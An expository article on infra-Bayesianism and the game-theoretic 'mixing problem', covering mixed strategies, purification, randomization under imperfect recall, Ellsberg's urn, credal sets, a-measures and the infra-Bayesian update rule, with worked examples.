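# Infra-Bayesianism and the mixing problem: does it tell an agent when to randomize and what to choose?

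## Why expected utility gives no reason to randomize

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot describe their surroundings exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent holds a set of probability distributions over how things might be, rather than the single distribution of an ordinary Bayesian agent, and judges each course of action by its worst expected result within that set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in 2020 with machine learning in mind, but it also bears on two much older questions in game theory. One is why a rational player would ever toss a coin to decide what to do. The other is which outcome rational players should aim for when a game has several stable ones. Under expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average value, but this rule settles neither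 question.

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which the puzzle arises. Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. Payoffs measure how much each player values each outcome. A pure strategy picks one action for certain, such as heads. A mixed strategy chooses at random with set probabilities, for example by tossing a fair coin. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the opponent is doing. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing only their own.

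No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium here, because the opponent wants to switch if the coins match and the agent wants to switch if they differ. But if both players toss fair coins, neither gains by switching, since any strategy wins half the time against a fair coin. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may mix. The classical motive for mixing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), is that an opponent who can predict your choice will beat you, so you should make it unpredictable even to yourself.

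### The linearity argument

That sounds like a reason to randomize. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, it isn't one. Suppose the agent believes that the opponent will show heads with probability q. If the agent shows heads with probability p, using a device that is independent of the opponent's coin, its expected payoff is the probability of a match:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − q) + p(2q − 1).

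For any fixed q, this is a straight line in p. If q is 0.6, heads is worth 0.6, tails is worth 0.4 and the fair coin is worth 0.5, so the agent should show heads rather than flip the coin. The line is flat only at q = 1/2, where every p is worth 1/2 and the fair coin is no better than heads, tails or a biased coin.

Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, concludes that classical decision theory permits a mixture only when the agent is indifferent between all the actions in it, and even then never requires one. Someone who mixes is choosing to know less about their own action than they could, and a classical agent should never go out of its way to know less. An agent that mixes out of indifference has nothing to regret however the coin lands, an advantage that is lost in theories where agents strictly prefer mixing.

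Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, puts the argument in a form that covers more than expected utility. Let V be whatever function an agent uses to score its options, mixtures included, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be any two options. V is convex if, for every r between 0 and 1,

V(rδ₁ + (1 − r)δ₂) ≤ rV(δ₁) + (1 − r)V(δ₂).

If V is convex, a mixture never scores above the weighted average of the actions it mixes. Under expected utility, it scores exactly that average. An average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so some pure action always scores at least as well as any mixture. Randomizing can therefore strictly help only if V is not convex, and even then V may peak at a pure action.

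This argument assumes that the opponent's choice does not causally depend on the agent's. The assumption fails if an adversary at rock-paper-scissors learns the agent's probabilities, though not the result of the draw, before moving. The agent should then obviously play each action a third of the time, and Icard sets such cases aside as trivial. Most opponents are merely shrewd, and a Bayesian can account for that without randomizing. A goalkeeper who suspects that the penalty taker has seen through the plan to dive left should revise q, the estimate of where the ball will go, and then dive to the likelier side for certain. The revision changes q, but expected utility is still linear in the goalkeeper's probability of diving left.

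### Three questions

Here, "the mixing problem" means three questions that expected utility leaves unanswered: why a rational agent should ever strictly prefer a mixed strategy, which probabilities it should use, and which equilibrium it should play when there are several. This is not an established term, and in the infra-Bayesian literature a "mixture" is usually a combination of hypotheses, not of actions.

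The second part is odd because each player's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium are the ones that keep the *other* player indifferent. Suppose we change only the agent's payoffs in matching pennies, so that it wins 2 for a match on heads and still 1 for a match on tails. In equilibrium the agent still shows heads half the time, because that keeps the opponent indifferent, while the opponent now shows heads only one time in three (the solution of 2q = 1 − q). The agent's payoffs therefore have no influence on its own probabilities, and it is unclear why the agent would care about keeping its opponent indifferent.

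A game without any conflict illustrates the third part. Two players each choose left or right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Both choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. In a third equilibrium, each tosses a fair coin and they match half the time. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not rank these three. Making one side better doesn't change this. In the game called HiLo, matching on left gives each player 2 and matching on right gives each player 1, and both are still equilibria. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses left with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 2/3, which is less than the 1 each would get by matching on right.

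Maximizing expected utility doesn't help with this, since it only means going where you think the other player is more likely to go. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, raised the same problem for equilibrium in general. Each player has reason to play their part only if they expect the other to do so. Aumann thought many people would find this "a plain old circular argument", most perplexing when there are several equilibria but troubling even when there is only one.

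### Harsanyi's purification

In 1973, John Harsanyi argued that players only appear to mix. The payoffs in a game matrix are approximations, and real players have small private moods that make them slightly favor one action. In matching pennies, we can model each player's mood as a bonus for showing heads, equal to ε times a number δ. Each player knows their own δ, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 2. Each player then has a cutoff and shows heads whenever their δ is above it.

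With ε = 0.1, the equilibrium cutoffs are about 0.42 for the agent and 0.56 for the opponent, so the agent shows heads about 53% of the time and the opponent about 48%. With ε = 0.01, the figures are 50.25% and 49.75%. As the bonus shrinks to nothing, both tend to one half, the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Yet neither player ever tosses a coin, and except exactly at the cutoff each strictly prefers what they do. (Zollman works a version of this example and reports a single probability for both players. The two in fact differ slightly, though the limit is the same.)

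Poker is a less artificial case, and Richard Bellman and David Blackwell showed in 1949 that a player can bluff at the right rate without randomizing. In Zollman's simplified version, each player antes 1 and is dealt a random number between 0 and 1, and the higher number wins. The responder's number is face up and the bettor's is hidden. The bettor may bet 2 more, and the responder may then call or fold. If the responder's number is 0.5, a bettor with a losing number should bluff half the time. The bettor could toss a coin, or could bluff on every number below 0.25 and never on those between 0.25 and 0.5. The responder can't tell the difference, because the bettor's hidden number is already random.

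Purification explains the proportions only by assuming that each player already responds correctly to the other's cutoff, so that they are already in equilibrium in the game with moods. It does not help players choose between equilibria. Harsanyi's theorem covers almost every mixed equilibrium, so purification does not rule out the wasteful coin-tossing equilibrium of the left-right game, which remains alongside the two good ones. Purification also weakens the case for mixing deliberately because, as Zollman objects, a player who can be unpredictable enough while always doing what they strictly prefer has no reason to use a random device.

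### Mixtures as other people's beliefs

In Aumann's interpretation, each player picks a definite action, and the probabilities in a "mixed strategy" describe how unsure the other players are about it. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives conditions under which these beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture, meaning the probabilities the other assigns to the actions that the first player might take.

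Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the agent conjectures that the opponent will show heads with probability 0.6. A rational agent then shows heads for certain. The opponent knows the agent's conjecture and knows that the agent is rational, so the opponent expects heads and shows tails. But the agent also knows the opponent's conjecture and could have predicted tails, which makes its conjecture of 0.6 untenable. The only conjectures consistent with this reasoning give each player probability one half of showing heads. With three or more players, the theorem also requires that the players share a common prior, so that their beliefs differ only because their information differs, and that their conjectures be common knowledge. Conjectures are common knowledge when everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

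This is an elegant account of what the probabilities mean, but it doesn't tell the player what to do. In HiLo, suppose that each player thinks the other will go left with probability 1/3, and that both know all of this. Each is then indifferent between left and right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one may go left and the other right, so that both get nothing, even though both are rational and every condition of the theorem is met. Their actions are then not in equilibrium, although their beliefs are. Aumann and Brandenburger say openly that their framework is descriptive and does not suggest actions.

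Choosing an equilibrium gets harder without the assumption that players know each other's conjectures. Aumann showed in 1987 that players with a common prior who all maximize expected utility given what they know end up in a correlated equilibrium, a looser notion than Nash equilibrium in which players may act on related signals. In the left-right game, both could watch one public coin and go left on heads and right on tails. The coin can have any bias, so the game has infinitely many correlated equilibria, compared with three Nash equilibria.

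Philip Reny and Arthur Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (2004) tries to combine the belief reading with the older idea of concealment. Each player has a private probability that the opponent will find out their mixed strategy, and in the resulting equilibrium almost every type of player is strictly optimizing. The agent now has a strict reason to randomize because the opponent's choice may depend on the agent's mixture, a dependence that Icard's argument excludes.

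### Randomizing because one forgets

Icard thinks there are still good reasons to randomize, which come from the limits of actual agents. The first is that an agent with no time left to think should toss a coin if that looks like its best option. The second concerns memory and applies even to an agent with unlimited time to work out the best plan.

Suppose a driver will meet 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping wears out the car at a compounding rate, so K stops cost 1.1^K in total. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, at an expected cost of about 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't carry out that plan. For that driver, always stopping costs 28.1, always skipping costs 70 on average, and skipping each sign with probability 0.1 costs about 27.4 on average, which is less than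 either.

The linearity argument still holds for a single coin toss, at the start of the journey, between always stopping and always skipping. Such a toss would cost between 28.1 and 70. The forgetful driver gains by randomizing afresh at every sign, which produces a pattern of behaviour that no mixture of the driver's two deterministic plans can reproduce.

Icard's other main example has the same structure. An agent watches tosses of a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, with both equally likely. It must keep guessing which, and it can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule starts by guessing 99% and switches permanently to 90% at the first tails. Its guess has about a 68% chance of being right after 100 tosses and barely better than an even chance after 500, because even the 99% coin eventually lands tails. An agent that also switches back to 99% with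 probability 0.03 whenever it sees heads stays right about 77% of the time indefinitely.

The best-known problem of this kind is the absent-minded driver, which comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. In Zollman's retelling, a professor drives home past two identical barns and can't remember at either whether she has already passed one. Turning after the first barn leaves her hopelessly lost, worth 0. Turning after the second gets her home, worth 3. Missing both turns is worth 1. If she turns at each barn with probability p, her expected payoff is

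3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p − 2p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/8. Always turning gets her 0 and never turning gets her 1, so here a mixed strategy is strictly better than anything pure.

Whether she would stick to the plan is disputed. When she reaches a barn, Zollman has her assign probability 3/7 to its being the second, which makes turning now worth 9/7. Zollman takes this to be more than keeping to the plan is worth. But on the same probabilities, the value of the plan has also risen to 9/7, the weighted average of 9/8 if she is at the first barn and 3/2 if she is at the second. As long as she holds fixed what she will do at the other barn, she has no reason to deviate. This fits the view of Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, who replied to Piccione and Rubinstein in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning and acting call for different considerations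 but are not inconsistent with each other.

So forgetful agents have a strict reason to randomize, and the payoffs determine the proportions. But this reason has nothing to do with opponents. A single round of matching pennies doesn't depend on memory, and for a player with perfect recall, expected utility is again linear in the mixing probability, so no mixture beats the best pure strategy. Zollman calls the driver's case a victory for randomization but not really for mixing, since randomizing lets the driver reach an outcome (getting home) that no pure strategy could.

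### Realizability, and where infra-Bayesianism came from

Apart from the cases of forgetting, everything above depends on q, the agent's belief about its opponent, which expected utility takes as given. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each a full description of how its environment might behave, and reweights them as evidence comes in. The usual guarantee is that it will eventually act as if it had known the right hypothesis all along. This guarantee depends on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In games the same assumption is called "grain of truth", and important theorems on learning in repeated games depend on it. This is a strong assumption, because, as Diffractor and Vanessa argue in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, when the environment is harder to compute than the learner, no hypothesis simple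 enough for the learner to use can describe it perfectly. A world that contains the learner, and perhaps other agents more complex than the learner, is always harder to compute than the learner. Two players trying to model each other face much the same problem.

Diffractor is Alexander Appel's username, and Vanessa is Vanessa Kosoy. Their introduction opened a series on the forum LessWrong in August 2020, after five months of work. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled in the proofs and wrote everything up. They wanted guarantees of good behaviour for an agent that can't learn its whole environment but can learn some property of it, such as that every other bit in a stream of data is 0. A hypothesis is then the set of all environments compatible with that property, and the agent picks whatever does best in the worst case.

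The founding posts list game theory as a later application. Randomizing was not the aim, and the agents in these posts do not randomize themselves. Each follows a deterministic policy, a rule that fixes one action for each possible history. To toss a coin, such an agent has to send a request to a random number generator in its environment, and the generator may be biased, open to the opponent's inspection, or missing.

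## Beliefs as sets of probability distributions

In matching pennies, the agent needed a probability q that its opponent would show heads. An agent with no good reason to choose one value of q can keep a range of values instead. Philosophers, statisticians and economists had worked out how to do this long before infra-Bayesianism, and the economists were largely responding to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961.

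### Ellsberg's urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion you don't know. You bet on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn, and you win 1 if you are right and 0 otherwise. Would you rather bet on red or on black? If each bet covered two colours, would you rather bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow"?

Many people choose red the first time and "black or yellow" the second, each time taking the bet whose chance of winning they know. But no single probability distribution is consistent with both choices. Let x be the probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − x. Preferring red to black requires x < 1/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, so preferring "black or yellow" requires 2/3 > 1 − x, which means x > 1/3. Risk aversion can't explain the choices either, since all four bets have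 the same two possible payoffs.

The two choices differ only in that neither bet pays on yellow in the first, and both do in the second. Anyone who maximizes expected utility obeys the sure-thing principle, under which a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them. People who make the choices Ellsberg described violate this principle.

Hill's *Decision under Uncertainty* (2018) describes a version with two urns of black and white balls. You know that one urn is half black, and you know nothing about the proportions in the other. People tend to prefer betting on the known urn whichever colour they have to bet on, and later experiments confirmed this. John Maynard Keynes had used the same pair of urns in 1921 to argue that evidence has weight. He thought that the probability of white is 1/2 for both urns, but that the evidence for that figure has more weight for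 the known urn. A Bayesian can represent this difference, for instance through beliefs about what each urn contains, but Hill points out that the difference then doesn't affect what the Bayesian chooses.

### Credal sets and the maximin rule

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its own boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every weighted average of its members. If only two things can happen, a credal set is just an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. The set "at most 1/4 or at least 3/4" is not convex, because it leaves out 1/2, the average of 1/4 and 3/4. For Ellsberg's urn, with the colours in the order red, black, yellow, the natural credal set is

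C = {(1/3, x, 2/3 − x) : 0 ≤ x ≤ 2/3}.

The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of C. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

If f is a payoff that depends on which ball comes up, its lower expectation is its smallest expected value over the members of the set:

E_C[f] = min over P in C of E_P[f].

The maximin rule is to choose the policy with the highest lower expectation. Writing u(π) for the payoff that results from policy π, the agent picks the π that maximizes

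min over P in C of E_P[u(π)].

Diffractor and Vanessa call the imagined adversary who picks the worst member of the set Murphy. They add that the result is only a guaranteed minimum, and that an agent without a real adversary will do better. Murphy's choices for the four bets are as follows.

| Bet | Expected payoff | Worst x | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Black | x | 0 | 0 |
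| Red or yellow | 1 − x | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

So a maximin agent prefers red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", just as Ellsberg's subjects did. It can do so because the worst distribution changes with the bet. Against a bet on black, Murphy fills the urn with yellow balls, and against "red or yellow" with black ones. In general, if a bet pays r on red, s on black and t on yellow, its lower expectation is

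r/3 + (2/3) min(s, t).

The agent values each bet as if all sixty unknown balls had whichever colour pays less.

(Strictly speaking, only 61 compositions of the urn are possible, so x can't take every value between 0 and 2/3. Filling in the gaps does no harm. The expected payoff of any bet is a straight line in x, so its minimum is at one end of the interval. For the same reason, replacing any set of distributions with the smallest credal set that contains it never changes a lower expectation.)

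The agent doesn't have to be completely ignorant to have these preferences. Suppose it learns that there are at least 15 black balls and at least 15 yellow ones, so that x lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Black is now worth 1/6 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/2, so the agent still has both preferences. Any interval with 1/3 strictly inside it produces them. If the interval shrinks to the single value 1/3, the agent becomes an ordinary Bayesian, who is indifferent in both choices.

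On the podcast AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked Kosoy roughly why an agent should not just average over the set. In the urn example, a uniform average over C makes black as likely as red, so an agent using it would not have Ellsberg's preferences. In reply, Kosoy discussed learning a hypothesis such as "every other bit in a stream is 0". This hypothesis leaves the remaining bits open, so its credal set includes distributions far too complex for the agent to compute. Any average the agent can use is a single computable distribution, which also makes definite predictions about the remaining bits, and these may be badly wrong. In Kosoy's phrase, Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

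The urn is simpler than most situations infra-Bayesianism is meant for, because your bet doesn't affect the ball. Usually an agent's actions affect what it later sees, so a hypothesis has to supply a separate credal set for each policy. Each set contains the distributions over complete histories of actions and observations that might result from following that policy. The agent finds the worst case in each policy's set and picks the policy whose worst case is best. Diffractor and Vanessa call this map from policies to sets a belief function. They treat it as more basic than a set of environments, because adding an environment to a set sometimes makes no difference that an agent could detect, whatever policy it follows.

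Credal sets are enough for much of infra-Bayesianism. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which Kosoy and Appel now recommend as an introduction in place of their own posts, doesn't go beyond them until its fifth and last part. Gelb works with losses instead of payoffs, so the rule becomes minimax, which chooses the policy whose largest expected loss is smallest. This is the same rule if a loss is 1 minus a payoff.

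### From credal sets to infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the probability distributions in a credal set with a-measures. An a-measure consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, where neither λ nor b is negative. It assigns a payoff f the value

λ E_μ[f] + b.

An ordinary distribution has scale 1 and offset 0. Kosoy told AXRP that the extra numbers are used for updating. The scale records how probable the agent's present situation was initially, and the offset records the value the agent expected in situations that did not arise. The next section explains why maximin agents need both numbers.

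Even before any updating, a-measures can express beliefs that credal sets can't. Suppose an agent's belief contains two a-measures. In the first, rain has probability 0.8, the scale is 1 and the offset is 0. In the second, rain has probability 0.2, and the scale and the offset are both 0.5. A bet that pays 1 if it rains has value 0.8 under the first and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 under the second, so its lower expectation is 0.6. If the bet pays only 0.5, the values are 0.4 and 0.55, and the lower expectation is 0.4. Halving the payoff therefore reduces the lower expectation by only a third, whereas with a credal set it would always reduce it by half.

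This can reverse a choice. Suppose we add a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 under both a-measures. With a prize of 1, heads is worth 0.7 and rain 0.6, so the agent bets on heads. With a prize of 0.5, heads is worth 0.35 and rain 0.4, so it bets on rain. According to Hill, expected utility and maximin with a set of priors both satisfy an axiom that forbids such reversals by requiring that the size of the prize not affect which of two events you would rather bet on. Infra-Bayesian agents can violate this axiom, so the framework differs in substance from the economists' theory, though the difference seems to be a by-product of Kosoy and Appel's search for an update rule.

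The fifth part of Gelb's series, *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, offers a more intuitive way to think about such beliefs. Gelb starts from "contributions", which are lists of nonnegative numbers that add up to at most 1. When we switch from payoffs to losses, the second a-measure in the weather example becomes the contribution that gives 0.1 to rain and 0.4 to dry weather. This is the distribution (0.2, 0.8) with half its mass missing, and the missing half adds no loss. Gelb treats a suitable set of contributions as a fuzzy set of distributions, in which a distribution can have any degree of membership from 0 to 1. Here (0.8, 0.2) belongs fully and (0.2, 0.8) belongs to degree 0.5, so (0.2, 0.8) determines the value of a bet only when its expected loss is more than twice that of (0.8, 0.2). A credal set is the special case in which every distribution either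 belongs fully or doesn't belong at all, and infra-Bayesians call such a belief "crisp".

An infradistribution is a closed, convex, nonempty set of a-measures that meets a few further conditions. It must be normalized, so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 has value 1. This corresponds to probabilities adding up to 1, and the two a-measures about the weather satisfy it. The value must also vary continuously with the payoffs. Finally, the set must include every a-measure that could never be the worst case for any payoff between 0 and 1. Including them changes no decision but ensures that two infradistributions differ only if they assign different values to some payoff.

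Some of the added points give negative probability to some outcomes and have an offset large enough to make up for it, which is why the original posts use the term signed a-measures, or sa-measures. Diffractor and Vanessa liken them to the negative probabilities of quantum mechanics, which appear in intermediate steps but never in the final results. A computer program can leave these points out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a small working agent that stores only the corners of each set, since nothing else can affect a lower expectation. The set for Ellsberg's urn has two corners, all sixty balls black and all sixty yellow.

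Kosoy prefers a different picture, in which the sets disappear. A probability distribution is a device for taking expected values, so we can identify it with the function that turns each payoff f into its expected value. That function is linear. An infradistribution likewise corresponds to the function h that turns each payoff into its lower expectation, and h is concave:

h(rf + (1 − r)g) ≥ r h(f) + (1 − r) h(g), for every r between 0 and 1.

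The function h is concave because each a-measure values payoffs along a straight line, and the minimum of several straight lines can only bend downwards. It is also monotone, meaning that a payoff which is at least as good in every case never gets a lower value. Conversely, every concave, monotone function on payoffs between 0 and 1 that is uniformly continuous and normalized comes from exactly one infradistribution. This kind of correspondence is called Legendre–Fenchel duality. In these terms, infradistributions differ from probability distributions only in that h may be concave, while an ordinary expectation has to be linear.

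The urn illustrates concavity. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0. But half of each, which pays 0.5 on either colour, is worth 1/3, because Murphy can't make both colours scarce at once. This hedging matters for the mixing problem. Icard's argument against randomizing applied to agents that score their options with a convex function, and a function that gives a hedge a strictly higher value than either of its parts is not convex. An agent with such a function could strictly prefer to toss a coin between black and yellow, provided that tossing the coin counts as holding half of each bet.

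### Weighing hypotheses, or leaving them side by side

An agent with several hypotheses, each of them a credal set or an infradistribution, can combine them in two ways. It can give them weights, as a Bayesian would. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture and define it as the set of all weighted averages that take one member from each hypothesis:

Σ wᵢΨᵢ = {Σ wᵢaᵢ : aᵢ in Ψᵢ}, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

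Or it can put all the members into one set without any weights, which they call a Knightian mixture. It is simply a union.

Suppose an event could have any probability from 0 to 1 under hypothesis A, but has probability 0.8 under hypothesis B. One bet pays 1 if the event happens, and another pays 1 if it doesn't.

| Belief | Bet on the event | Bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0 |
| B alone | 0.8 | 0.2 |
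| Equal weights | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Union | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, Murphy can choose any probability in A, but B still has half the weight. The bet on the event is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the bet against it 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. We get the same two values if we describe the mixture as a single credal set in which the probability of the event runs from 0.4 to 0.9. Kosoy explained on AXRP that, in general, averaging the worst cases of several hypotheses is equivalent to finding the worst case in one combined set. The two are equivalent because Murphy chooses separately within each hypothesis, so the minimum of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the minimums.

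B makes no difference in the union, because A already contains every probability that B does. Adding a hypothesis to a union can only lower the agent's values or leave them unchanged, and a hypothesis of total ignorance makes all the others irrelevant. The weights matter because, without them, an agent that wanted to allow for the possibility that it knows nothing would have to act as if it knew nothing.

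The weights also let the agent learn. Take two hypotheses about a stream of bits. Under the first, every even-numbered bit is 0. Under the second, every even-numbered bit is the toss of a fair coin. Both leave the odd-numbered bits entirely open. With equal weights, a bet that a given even bit will be 0 is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Now suppose the agent looks at the first five even bits and finds that all are 0. This had probability 1 under every member of the first hypothesis and 1/32 under every member of the second, so Bayes' rule raises the weight of the first to 32/33. The bet that the next even bit will be 0 is now worth about 0.985. Bets on single odd bits were worth 0 at the start and are still worth 0. The agent has learned the pattern in half of its data without ever having had a theory of the other half. (The calculation is this simple because the members of each hypothesis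 agree on how probable the evidence was. When they disagree, the agent needs the update rule of the next section.)

An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over partial descriptions of the world. Unlike complete descriptions, several of these can be true at once, such as "every even bit is 0" and "every odd bit is 0". If those are the agent's only hypotheses, with weights w and 1 − w, a bet on an even bit being 0 is worth w and a bet on an odd bit being 0 is worth 1 − w. The agent can't be confident of winning both bets, even if every bit in the stream is 0. To exploit both patterns, it needs a third hypothesis, that every bit is 0. The weights are therefore not quite probabilities that the hypotheses are true.

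An infra-Bayesian agent can assign probabilities to whole hypotheses while refusing to assign them inside a hypothesis, which may seem inconsistent. One justification starts from an ordinary prior over complete descriptions of the world, with simpler descriptions getting more weight. Most of these are too complex to compute with, so we can replace each one with a coarser description that keeps only its manageable features, leaves the rest open, and has the same weight. The result is a prior over credal sets. This seems reasonable, but the resulting prior depends on the choice of coarse descriptions. An agent that distrusts even the weights can nest the two operations, assigning probabilities to some possibilities and leaving others open. In one experiment, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent ordinary probabilities for how often two slot machines pay out, but none for whether the better-paying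 machine was a trap.

### What is old and what is new

Hill notes that philosophers call sets of probabilities credal sets, while statisticians call them imprecise probabilities and economists call them multiple priors. According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that it is reasonable to make decisions with a set of distributions. His 1980 book helped establish such sets as a way to represent belief. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field one of its standard foundations, a theory of "lower previsions", which are closely related to the lower expectations above.

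Levi and Walley both used decision rules other than maximin. Levi's rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the set. In a choice between red and black, it allows both, since red is best when x is below 1/3 and black is best when x is above 1/3. Walley defended a unanimity rule, under which one option beats another only if it is better according to every member of the set, so red and black are unranked. Ellsberg's preferences therefore come from combining the set with the maximin rule, not from the set alone. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved that an agent's preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms if and only if they can be represented by maximin with some set of priors and some utility function. The axioms drop the sure-thing principle but still require a complete and consistent ranking of all options. Statisticians had a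 similar rule called Gamma-maximin.

Kosoy has acknowledged this debt. On AXRP, Kosoy recalled having only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when the idea came, and described the "main novelty" as the link to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. But Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, had already published work in 2005 on agents that plan for the worst case over a set of possible models of their environment. Aryal and colleagues see the main difference between this work and infra-Bayesianism in how they represent uncertainty. The earlier models usually assume an environment that does not respond to the agent's policy, and they have no counterpart to a-measures or to the infra-Bayesian way of updating them.

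The clearest novelties are the scale, the offset and the update rule they make possible. Specialists in imprecise probability have several ways to revise a credal set, and *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) states that no single operation deserves to be called "the" update. The scale does have a precedent. A reader of *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* pointed out that the objects Gelb calls contributions correspond one-to-one to the weighted probability distributions that Joe Halpern had studied. Halpern and Leung use these distributions to minimize regret, the shortfall from the best available option, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent maximizes its worst expected payoff.

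## How the beliefs are updated, and why the rule looks at what did not happen

An agent that holds a credal set needs a way to revise it when evidence comes in. The obvious way is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set and keep all the results, which economists call full Bayesian or prior-by-prior updating. However, an agent that updates this way may drop a plan in the situation the plan was made for.

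*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) illustrates this by adding a step to Ellsberg's urn. Someone draws the ball and tells you only whether it is yellow. If it isn't, you bet on red or black. Suppose you win 1 if the ball is yellow. Planning to pick black is then the same as holding the bet "black or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 2/3. Planning to pick red is the same as holding "red or yellow", which has a lower expectation of 1/3, so a maximin agent plans to pick black.

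Now the agent learns that the ball is not yellow. If black had probability x before, Bayes' rule gives it probability x/(1/3 + x) and gives red the rest. As x runs from 0 to 2/3, the probability of black rises from 0 to 2/3 and that of red falls from 1 to 1/3. Black is therefore worth 0 and red is worth 1/3, so the agent picks red. The agent had foreseen this message and had already decided what to do if it came.

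Changing how the agent conditions won't help if the new rule uses only what is still possible. Suppose yellow had paid 0 instead. The agent would then have planned to pick red, because red's lower expectation is 1/3 and black's is 0. Once yellow is ruled out, the two problems are identical, with the same evidence and the same prizes left to win. An agent that looks only at those must pick the same colour in both, so it breaks one of its two plans.

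### The rule step by step

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by recording what it stood to win on yellow. Its beliefs consist of a-measures, each with a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b. Let L equal 1 where the observed event holds and 0 elsewhere, and let g be the payoff the agent would have received in the cases now ruled out. The update has three steps.

1. In each a-measure, delete the probability of everything outside the observed event, without scaling the remainder back up to 1.
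2. Add to the offset the value that the agent expected from the deleted part.
3. Renormalize the whole set, so that a guaranteed payoff of 0 is again worth 0 and a guaranteed payoff of 1 is again worth 1. To do this, subtract the same number from every offset and then divide all the scales and offsets by another.

Aryal and colleagues write the first two steps as

(λμ, b) ↦ (λμL, b + λE_μ[(1 − L)g]).

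In the urn with a prize of 1 on yellow, the distribution (1/3, x, 2/3 − x) keeps a weight of 1/3 on red and x on black, and gets an offset of 2/3 − x. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 + (2/3 − x) = 1 − x, which is lowest at x = 2/3, where it equals 1/3. A bet on black is worth x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3 for every x. These are the two values the agent started with, so it picks black, as planned. (The third step changes nothing in this case, because payoffs of 0 and 1 already have the right values.)

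Prior-by-prior updating in effect lets Murphy choose the urn's contents again after the message. Murphy would choose sixty yellow balls to hurt a bet on black, but with that urn the agent would probably have won already. The offset accounts for that probable win, so Murphy has to choose one urn for both branches.

The scale of the remainders matters too. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, an observation has probability 0.5 under one distribution and 0.01 under another. Prior-by-prior updating then treats the two distributions equally, although the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, compare this to consulting a panel of experts and paying as much attention to those who have practically been proven wrong as to those who were right. Leaving the remainders unscaled, at 0.5 and 0.01, preserves the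 difference.

These scales alone would make things worse, because no payoff could be worth more than 0.01 under the second distribution, which would then usually be the worst case. The offsets correct for this. If the agent expected 0.6 in the other branches under both distributions, the offsets are 0.3 and 0.594. A payoff f is then worth 0.3 + 0.5f under the first distribution and 0.594 + 0.01f under the second. The first is the worst case whenever f is below 0.6, and what the agent does now has almost no effect on the value under the second.

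We can also write the rule without sets. Let h be the function that gives lower expectations, and write (f, g) for the payoff that equals f inside the observed event and g outside it. The updated value of f is

[h(f, g) − h(0, g)] / [h(1, g) − h(0, g)].

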